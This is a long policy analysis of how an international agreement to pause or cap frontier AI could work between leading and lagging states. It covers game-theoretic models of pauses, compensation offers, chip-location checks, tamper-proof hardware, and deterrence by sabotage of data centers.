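| Rivals are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
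| Leading state expects 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leading state expects 60 percent | 2.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

A lagging state with as much compute as its rival relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Even if it starts six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, but the agreement needs catching up to take at least 6.89 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, that minimum would fall to 3.45 months and the two states could at least begin a pause.

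It is hard to design a cap that is both fair and durable. An equal ceiling on compute brings the rivals closest to parity, where a pause on capability is hardest to enforce. A freeze on compute would keep the ratio at 5:1 and stop the growth that shortens the response window. The freeze would therefore make a pause last longest, but it is also the term that a lagging state hoping to catch up has most reason to reject.

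The result for unequal stakes shows that the lagging state's consent fails first. If the leading state expects 55 percent of control in a race, the lagging state expects 45 percent. The lagging state's payoff from a joint pause falls to 2.32 and its payoff from a race falls to 0.88, but a successful breakout still brings it 3.2. Its gain from cooperating therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.44, and cheating becomes more tempting. The necessary window lengthens from 6.89 months to 8.94, and the last supportable date moves forward to month 10.8.

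In Gan's equations, a joint pause gives each state the same share of control it would get in a race. A state that expects to lose the race therefore also gets a small share of the benefits of peace, which helps explain why it is less willing to pause.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. As long as compute keeps growing and the other inputs stay fixed, the window shrinks whatever the payoffs, but with different payoffs the example could as easily have ended in month 3 or month 30.

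Cooperation depends especially on how dangerous a race would be. The AI Futures Project's scenario puts the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development at 75 percent. When Gan uses the scenario's risks in the game, a race is so dangerous that the leading state would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout. Its threat to restart therefore isn't believable during the first six months, and cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, cooperation is worth less and is supportable only until month 0.1, which is practically never. An agreement on these terms can thus work only if governments believe that a race is very dangerous, but not so dangerous that they would let a rival win it.

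The game also applies only if the temporary lead from a breakout is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it to disable its rival's weapons. In one simulation, the lagging state cheats from the first day while the leading state stays paused for the full three years. The lagging state overtakes it, but the leading state restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the lagging state has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as its rival's.

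The model also has only two players. A third state that hadn't signed could keep developing the technology, and both players would then have to worry about it too. Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and their visits cost money but don't expose military secrets. If inspections also made a state easier to attack, the weaker side in arms would probably tolerate less monitoring than the equations allow. Gan's dates are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a state like China, which is behind the United States in AI and also weaker in arms.

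### When do lagging states take more risks?

Gan's model fixes the lagging state's safety work at half the leading state's full-speed rate of learning, but in a real race the lagging state might cut corners to catch up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) lets states choose how careful to be. Gan describes its central question as how risk depends on what states know about each other's capabilities and on how decisive the race is.

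To see why decisiveness matters, suppose winning is worth 5 and losing is worth 1, as in Gan's game. With a careful program, the lagging state has a 10 percent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.4. A careless program adds a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe worth nothing, but raises the chance of winning to 30 percent if there is no catastrophe. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1), or 1.76, so the state does better by choosing the careless program.

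If losing is worth 3, because the winner shares the benefits and leaves the loser alone, a careful program has an expected value of 3.2 and a careless one 2.88, so the state has no reason to be careless. A state that is very far behind also does better by being careful, even if losing is worth just 1. If carelessness raises its chance of winning only from 1 to 2 percent, the expected value is 1.04 for a careful program and 0.86 for a careless one. The danger comes from a state that is close enough for carelessness to improve its chances much and that expects to suffer badly if it loses.

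*Racing to the Precipice*, an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, found that danger can rise as competitors learn more about one another's capabilities. A state that discovers its rival is just ahead may hurry more than it might have without knowing. Inspections that make a pause possible could therefore make a race more dangerous if the pause collapsed.

These models leave it unclear whether a cap would make a lagging state more careful. A cap could encourage a secret and careless program if it held the state just behind a hostile rival, but it should discourage one if it made losing less damaging.

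### Would slowing the lagging state help?

Gan finds that the leading state can lengthen its response window by slowing its rival. Cutting the lagging state's research speed by a quarter, roughly what chip controls are meant to do, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving how fast the lagging state learns from the leading state, through better research security, raises it to 14.9 months. To the leading state, both measures look like useful preparation for an agreement.

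The lagging state may see the controls differently if they also worsen its prospects in a race, because that changes what it gains by signing. Suppose the controls that added 1.5 months to the window also raised the leading state's expected share of control from 50 to 55 percent. The agreement would then need a window about two months longer, which is more than the controls added, so they would have made cooperation harder overall. Gan notes that these two effects could work in opposite directions but does not link them in the model, and nobody knows how far a given set of controls would shift the expected shares.

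The result also depends on the terms. Suppose the agreement promised each state half of control even though the leading state expected 55 percent in a race. With those payoffs, Gan's condition gives a necessary window of about 7.0 months, close to the original 6.89, and cooperation is supportable until about month 18 instead of month 10.8. The lagging state would gain 1.62 from cooperating and the leading state 1.38. Pressure can therefore make a lagging state more willing to sign, but only if the agreement promises it a larger share of control than it would expect from a race under that pressure.

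A state that signs because controls have made a race hopeless may still be dissatisfied with the agreement. It is worse off than it was before the controls, and it has reason to look for a way out once its own chip industry improves. It would also have to trust its rival to honor the equal split after the rival had been ahead for several more years, which is the same commitment problem.

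## What could an agreement offer the states that are behind?

A limit on frontier AI could deprive a lagging state of its chance to catch up, some of the civilian benefits of better models, or its ability to resist a rival that is already ahead. Compensation for one of these losses may not make up for another. Money wouldn't protect China from an American military advantage, and a limit on American weapons would do little for Kenya's economy.

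### Access to models, computing power or revenue

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes what a leading state could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, or some of the money that AI earns. The leading state could offer these only to states that follow agreed safety rules. A state that gave up its own frontier program would still get some of the benefits the program might have brought.

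*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to examine when a leader could end a race by sharing technology. In the model, two states do research, which can produce discoveries but can also cause accidents that harm both. One discovery will eventually turn out to be "transformative AI", which wins the race for the state that makes it, but nobody knows in advance which discovery that will be. Under the sharing deal, only the leader does research. For each new discovery it makes, it gives the lagging state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the lagging state starts its own research, both go back to racing.

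Suppose a discovery is worth half a point a year to each state if both have it, and a full point to the leader if only the leader has it. If the leader has ten discoveries and the lagging state has six of them, the leader gets 7 points and the lagging state 3. If the leader then makes an eleventh discovery and shares a seventh, it gets 7.5 and the lagging state 3.5. The leader would get 8 if it shared nothing, so it gives up half a point a year in return for its rival staying out of the race. The lagging state saves the cost of research and both suffer fewer accidents, but the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first.

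Whether both sides accept depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the lagging state has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. With a lead of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to stop sharing. This pattern appears when discoveries are frequent and moderately valuable, the breakthrough is probably far off, and the stakes are high. High stakes help because they make the leader more afraid of a race. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the leader won't share, however large its lead.

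Sharing technology can also work where paying money fails. If the leader paid its rival to stop research, the gap would grow until the rival could no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader would then stop paying. The rival would foresee this and resume research earlier. The leader would foresee that and stop paying earlier still, so the deal would never begin. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, which preserves the threat. (For some values in the model the reverse is true, and only money works.)

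Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union added the treaty's promises of civil nuclear technology only after states without the bomb objected to their draft. However, this technology was probably a minor reason for most members to join.

The usual objection is that sharing technology would help the lagging state break out of the agreement. Stafford and Trager consider a version in which the lagging state can do research in secret while still receiving technology. In some cases it would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses the deal. In others, the cost of research and the risk that an accident would expose it outweigh the chance of winning, so the deal holds without any monitoring of the lagging state.

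This answer is less reassuring if the agreement requires both states to pause, because the leader then makes no new discoveries and any technology it hands over narrows the gap. If sharing closed a fifth of the gap in Gan's example, the lagging state could catch up in 10.7 months instead of 12, which would leave less time to respond to a violation. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

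A leader can reduce this risk by letting people use a model over the internet without giving them its weights. The leader can then watch for misuse and cut off access. But the recipient may come to depend on a service that the leader can withdraw or use to extract concessions. Chips on the recipient's own territory are harder to take back, which also makes them more useful for a breakout.

Safety methods may be easier to share than models. In Gan's example, a pause lasts longer if both states do the same safety research. The United States already gives China data on orbiting objects to prevent satellite collisions. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that joint safety research could also advance capabilities or expose sensitive information.

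The benefits offered so far are small. An American-led partnership pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. That is about what Anthropic spent per day on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Access to older models isn't worth much either while anyone can download models only a few months behind the best.

### Looser chip controls

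The United States could also compensate China by lifting some of its own restrictions. This would directly address China's lost chance to catch up, and a promise to sell China chips up to an agreed ceiling would help it reach that ceiling. The exception that let India buy civil nuclear technology is a partial precedent, though India got the exception without giving up its weapons.

American policy has recently moved the other way. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Data centers anywhere in the world will also need a license to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, which closes a gap in the earlier rules. China promised "necessary measures" in response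 (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

China may not value the chips enough for an offer of them to work, since it has held back approval for large imports of the H200s it can already buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the shortage of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

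China has good reason to doubt an offer that the next US administration could reverse. Delivering a large number of chips at the start would be more convincing than promising to sell them for ten years. Selling the machines that make chips would be more convincing still, since China could keep using them for some time after a new ban. But the United States would also find these offers the most dangerous. In Gan's example, a pause can't be sustained if the lagging state has as much compute as the leader, so any sales would need to stop well short of parity.

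### Security promises and limits on military AI

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent said in an interview that they agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This limits the leading state's military use of AI, but it does little to protect China from a more capable rival. A person could still approve an attack that AI had planned, using weapons that AI had designed. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

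A leader could instead promise not to use its advantage to attack a lagging state or overthrow its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how hard such a promise is to believe. In the model, State A is about to gain a decisive advantage. It knows whether it intends to abuse that advantage, but State B doesn't. A can send a costly signal of restraint, and B then decides whether to start a preventive conflict.

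Suppose that B would lose 30 from conflict and 100 from domination by A. B will wait only if it thinks there is less than a 30 percent chance that A is aggressive. A large sacrifice by A may not lower that estimate, because an aggressive A has more to gain from reaching its advantage undisturbed and may be willing to make the same sacrifice. To reassure B, A has to give up something that an aggressive state would especially want to keep, such as weapons that are mainly useful for a first strike.

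The interwar freeze on Pacific bases worked somewhat like this because it took away a means of attack and Japan could see whether the other powers were complying. The Budapest Memorandum put no such physical limit on Russia. An AI agreement might therefore reassure China more by limiting missile defenses or long-range strike weapons than by making a promise about software.

Middle powers are in a different position because many of them fear a state other than the leading one. Poland might accept a limit on its own AI in return for a firmer American promise of protection against Russia. It would still have to worry that a new American government might break the promise.

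### A deeper cut for the leader

In the worked example of compute caps, a freeze left the leading state with 10 units and the lagging state with 2. If the leader also gave up 4 units, the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 3:1. William Marcy asked for a similar concession in 1856 in return for giving up privateers. In Lippert's study, stronger states mostly made such concessions when they were short of money, so an expensive enough compute race might eventually persuade the leader to make one.

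An agreement could instead limit how many copies of a model each state may run for weapons work and AI research. In the earlier example, the leader runs 10,000 copies and the lagging state runs 2,000. A limit of 4,000 each would reduce the leader's advantage from five to one to two to one, and the lagging state could still double the number it runs.

But a leader that kept its extra chips could restart 6,000 copies almost at once. Reassigning the chips to civilian customers would cover their cost, but the danger would remain. Scrapping them would reassure the weaker state more, but American companies would lose a great deal of money, and the two states would move closer to the parity that makes a pause hard to enforce.

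### A share in decisions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. Other countries might get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could face sanctions if they refused to join.

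A seat matters because the rules can change after a state signs. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took in early 2025, and would monitor those above 10^22. The parties could change both numbers later, so a government without a vote would be accepting future limits it couldn't predict.

China would have an equal voice on such a council, which would address much of its objection to rules written by the states that are ahead. The Netherlands and Taiwan could argue that their companies' role in making chips gives them leverage. Kenya can't make that argument and would probably need a seat that rotated among African countries.

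A vote is less useful to a lagging state if the leader can ignore it. Under some proposals, such as the one in *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in controls (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the hardware itself would enforce the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a version in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. A key would give a lagging state real power over the leader, so it is hard to imagine the United States giving one to every member, though it might exchange keys with China.

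Giving every state a veto would also make the rules very hard to update, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have shown. For now, the main talks are between two governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

### Limits that change over time

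The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, placed lighter requirements on poorer countries at first. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs, the best-known group, by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, run by a committee on which rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats. China and India joined the treaty within about two years. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

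An AI agreement could similarly let lagging states keep adding compute until they reached a set amount, with a fund to pay for access to models in the meantime. It would matter a great deal whether that amount was set per country or per person. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China in total, but around 30 times as much per person. Equal compute per person would eventually give China four times the American total, which the United States would not accept.

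The ozone treaty was also an easier bargain because companies had substitutes for the banned chemicals and China's making more refrigerators did not threaten the United States. But extra years of AI development could help China gain a military advantage. A grace period may also be hard to end. In 2019 scientists traced at least 40 percent of an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC to eastern China, years after China was supposed to have stopped making it. A delay is therefore easiest to offer to states that are far from building frontier AI, but those states have the least use for it.

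Finke discusses a proposed cap on training compute that would last for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising it for all states. But if the cap rose for every state on the same day, the leader could use its spare chips immediately while a lagging state was still looking for some. A lagging state would therefore want its own cap to rise first.

Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly started building a frontier data center. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built one. The exit clause would make joining less risky for a lagging state, but the leader could leave too, and would restart with more chips.

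### Which terms suit which states?

The terms China would value most also reduce the American advantage most. States that only import AI would settle for much smaller concessions.

| Term | China | Middle powers | States that only import AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models or revenue | Limited value, since it builds its own | Useful if their companies can build on the models | Probably the most useful term |
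| Looser chip controls | Valuable if it trusts the supply | Valuable to those with money and energy | Little use without data centers |
| Security promises | Hard to believe from its main rival | Valuable to American allies | Depends on their neighbors |
| Deeper cut for the leader | Very valuable | Some value to those still trying to catch up | Little direct value |
| Share in decisions | Would probably insist on a veto | A seat, especially for chip suppliers | A shared seat or regional vote |
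| Later or looser limits | Valuable, but alarming to the United States | Useful if they might build frontier models | Easy to get but seldom needed |

Middle powers differ a good deal. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy, so it may care most about chips. Britain has researchers and an institute that tests models, so it might care more about helping to set standards.

These preferences suggest offering each group its own package, but separate deals could cause resentment. Countries that got only subsidized access to models might object to China getting a veto, much as many states objected to the nuclear powers' privileges.

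### Would shared danger make payment unnecessary?

In the bargaining example, a weaker state accepted a ban without compensation if the weapon did its owners enough harm. Uncontrolled AI might give every state a similar reason to accept limits, since a catastrophe could reach countries that have never built a model.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a pause can be in each state's own interest if it fears losing control of superintelligence enough. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified example with invented odds, a lagging state's rival has paused, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The lagging state has a 10 percent chance of winning if it also pauses and a 30 percent chance if it races and avoids a catastrophe. Pausing is therefore worth 0.1. Racing is worth 0.85 × 0.3, or 0.255, minus 0.15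 times the harm from a catastrophe, so pausing is better if the state values that harm at more than about 1.03, slightly more than the value of winning.

Pausing is then better only if the state thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.03 times as bad as winning would be good. If the winner shared enough benefits to make losing worth 0.3, the threshold would fall to 0.42. A state that expects compensation for coming second therefore needs less fear of catastrophe to stop racing. Roussel and colleagues also find cases where only the leader is afraid enough to pause, while the lagging state races to overtake it.

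Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason why the danger might restrain the leader first. They model two companies but think the model may also apply to the United States and China. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable AI is ahead of safety methods. Both companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader stops and waits for safety methods or its rival to catch up. The follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader, because its weaker AI adds nothing to the danger. On this view, shared danger might persuade a lagging state to stop at the leader's level, but it gives the state little reason to stay behind.

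The evidence on how governments see the danger is mixed. At a summit in September 2026, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In November they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Neither government is known to have offered to cap its own compute or models. The new American chip rule came three days before the November meeting, so any shared concern did not stop the United States from trying to preserve its lead.

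Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs of growing concern. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement on extinction risk. The letters, polls and statement are better evidence of what experts and the public think than of what the officials who would negotiate a treaty think.

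The early nuclear age suggests that fear of a technology may not be enough to make a state that is behind accept controls. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. It offered to give up its bombs, but only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted the American weapons destroyed first. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

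A government may refuse a limit even if it accepts that AI is dangerous. Suppose signing would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent but raise the chance of domination by a rival from 10 to 25 percent. If the state counts catastrophe as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss of 50, signing lowers the expected loss from catastrophe by 10 and raises the expected loss from domination by 7.5, so the state should sign. If its leaders think domination would be as bad as catastrophe, the second figure becomes 15 and they should refuse. Leaders who expect to lose power or be killed after a defeat may well judge the two equally bad.

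*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state avoids risky technology if its rivalry with the leader is moderate or it is not very capable, but may cut corners on safety to gain an advantage if it is capable and the rivalry is intense. A credible limit on the leader's weapons could ease the rivalry and so make a lagging state more responsive to the shared danger, even if its view of AI did not change.

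States that only import AI have a different reason not to join without compensation. Bolivia would suffer from a global catastrophe too, but its signature would barely change the odds of one, and it would benefit from a pause by the United States and China whether or not it signed. It also has little to give up, so reliable access to good models might be enough to bring it in. China's restraint would reduce the danger far more, but China has more to fear from an American lead and would probably ask for much more in return.

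## How could limits be checked and enforced without exposing the weaker side?

A lagging state that gave up its chance to catch up would want proof that the leader was keeping its side of the deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the checking into three jobs. Inspectors have to know where the chips are, make sure nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and confirm that anyone testing a model's abilities has the real model.

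Each job would also teach inspectors things unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors who count chips would learn the address, power supply and cooling system of a building that a rival might want to bomb. Those who examine what the chips are doing might see weapons research, intercepted messages or a company's training methods. Tests can show where a model fails, which would help anyone attacking a network that the model defends. As with missile launchers, a state with few sites has more to lose from this than a state with many.

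### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology determine how hard it is to limit: how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Wide use makes limits harder because inspectors checking the technology will also see much else. Civilian and military uranium enrichment plants look alike, but inspectors who visit one learn little about tanks or aircraft. Navies use warships for almost everything, but rivals can recognize a warship without going aboard.

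Prospects for agreement are worst when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Of the 24 weapons technologies they studied, five were in it for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. They found only one agreement that covered any of these while it was in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

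American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Bad relations don't fully explain the failures, since the same governments signed a treaty in 1979 on long-range missiles, which by then were easy to distinguish from civilian rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they own. Their argument is persuasive for a ban on military AI, because inspectors would have to read the software to know what it was for. A cap on compute avoids part of the problem if it applies to every training run above a certain size, because inspectors then only have to measure the run, not decide whether it is military. But inspections could still expose secrets, since the same building may hold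 a bank's records, a chatbot and an army's targeting software.

### Finding the chips

The simplest method is for each state to declare its chips and sites, and for inspectors to compare the declarations with sales records. Governments could start doing this now. Declarations reveal where the chips are and how many there are, but not what they are doing. They are also easy to falsify. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checking export paperwork as the least effective way to locate chips, since companies can forge documents or hide behind other firms.

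Sales records leave the owner or location of many AI chips unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had matched only 15 percent of the total to particular buildings. They think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. One percent of those would fill a data center of 10,000 chips, roughly the size below which satellites can't reliably detect one.

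| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Chance of spotting it from space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Almost none |

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single project, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. But the largest site it missed used only 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10. The actual detection limit might be nearer 3,000 chips, or it could be much higher if a government was trying to hide its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites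 of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although intelligence agencies may have better methods than those publicly known.

Satellites could help a good deal in enforcing a loose cap on training runs, but not a strict one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. At the speeds the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, and 10,000 would take a little over a day. Two other proposals would ban only runs above 10^27, which 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach. The institute's draft also estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a hidden cluster would become more useful over time.

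Satellites do lessen the transparency–security trade-off, since a rival can already photograph the outside of a building without anyone's permission.

### Checks at the data center

Visits are also possible now, and Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective but invasive, though even a visit can fail. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, inspectors were meant to see dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the missing machines. To avoid being fooled this way, inspectors have to check that the machines work, which brings them closer to whatever is running on them.

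Chips can also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in Beijing. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could introduce this method within about a year. It lessens the trade-off between verification and exposure because it reveals only the region a chip is in, not the building. But it doesn't work while a chip is in a warehouse, and Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

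It is harder to tell what chips are doing without looking at the work itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy. But that result comes from data centers that cooperated, and researchers haven't systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of an operator's declared jobs. They would need a data center that both rivals trusted not to leak the data, and none exists yet.

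Slowing the connections between groups of chips may be a better option. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly internally but give each group only a slow link to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would have to install and guard the links, but they wouldn't have to see what the chips were computing. New training methods that needed less communication would weaken the check.

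The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft relies on much more intrusive checks at first. Training runs using 10^22 to 10^24 calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and officials would get supervised access to all the code and data. A British company would have to reveal its methods to officials from the two countries with its strongest competitors. Sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visits. This would protect military secrets, but it would also give a state with many military data centers more places to cheat.

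Testing a model's abilities raises similar problems. Some Nvidia chips can already run code in a sealed area, which could let testers query a model without being able to copy it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would stop a determined government. The tests also still miss many important properties.

### Hardware that keeps secrets

A chip could be designed to show that its owner had followed a rule and reveal nothing else. It would contain a small extra processor that recorded or limited what the main chip did, inside a casing that disabled the chip if opened. In principle, this would remove most of the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing the weaker side, at least for declared chips.

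The technology for checking limits isn't ready. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A reliable meter for counting calculations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have one. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a device that could be added to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years.

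A lagging state would also have to trust the design. American companies design most AI chips, so China would worry about a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each rival bloc make its own version of the extra processor. Every chip would carry both versions and lock itself if the two disagreed. Other countries could trust the chips too, provided the blocs didn't collude.

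Inspectors would also need to watch the factories. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 1 percent chance if ten were altered. Such sampling would be useful against a large secret training program, but it would do little to stop someone from stealing a model, because one altered chip might be enough for that.

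*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a system that checks the data passing between a whole cluster and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Like the other hardware, it can't find chips that a state never declared.

Hardware that protects a state's secrets can still create a new weakness. The draft agreement lists remote shutdown as a possible control, and letting a rival switch off a state's chips may leave that state worse off than letting the rival know where they are.

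### Rules for members and outsiders

The draft would give members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000) into declared facilities. It also sketches six stages that lead up to these rules and then go beyond them.

1. American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems.
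2. They exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, including where the data centers are, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and try out the checks.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They allow it once they have solved the main problems.

A gradual start should suit a lagging state, which could see how the leader behaved before giving up much. But the lagging state would have to disclose the locations of its data centers in the second stage, before any limit applied to the leader.

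Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored compute from members, unless members later banned that too. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Members could not use these attacks as an excuse to take territory or change a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

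The United States and China would have far more protection than any other state. They would be the only initial members of the council that reviews such attacks, and the council decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Each could also veto a surprise inspection of its own territory, but Kenya and India could not. One of the draft's reasons for gathering chips in a few places is to make them easier to disable, so a state without a veto would make itself easier to attack by complying.

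### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage might restrain states without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, they would wreck its project, by hacking if possible and bombing if necessary. Every government could foresee this, so none would try to dominate the others. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

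In the draft agreement, two leading powers police everyone else. Deterrence by sabotage could instead let a lagging power restrain the leader. Hacking would then be an equalizing technology, since an attack costing a few million dollars might halt a data center worth billions. But only states with skilled hackers or long-range weapons, such as China and Russia, can make this threat. States without them, such as Kenya, would have to depend on others to act.

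Deterrence requires good spies rather than inspectors, and it gives the leading state a reason to hide and protect its data centers. Without an agreed limit, a lagging state would also have to guess when the leading state had gone too far, and a wrong guess could start a war.

Iran's experience suggests that sabotage delays a weapons program more than it deters one. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in about 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and fifteen years later both countries bombed its nuclear sites. Delay could matter more in AI, where a few months might decide a race.

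### Would pressure bring weaker states in?

Members can pressure a state into signing an agreement without making the agreement any more attractive to it. Suppose a limit would leave a state 10 worse off, but staying out would leave it 15 worse off because members would withhold chips. The state signs, but it is still 10 worse off than if the agreement had never existed, so it has a reason to cheat or leave when the pressure eases. If members instead offered it a payment of 12 to join, it would also sign, and it would end up 2 better off.

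Refusing to sell chips would probably be enough to get most states that only import AI to join an agreement, because they have no other supplier and little to give up. It might also work on American allies, as threats to withdraw support worked on South Korea and Taiwan when they had nuclear programs. Coe and Vaynman's account of the nuclear treaty suggests that such pressure is practical only if few states resist.

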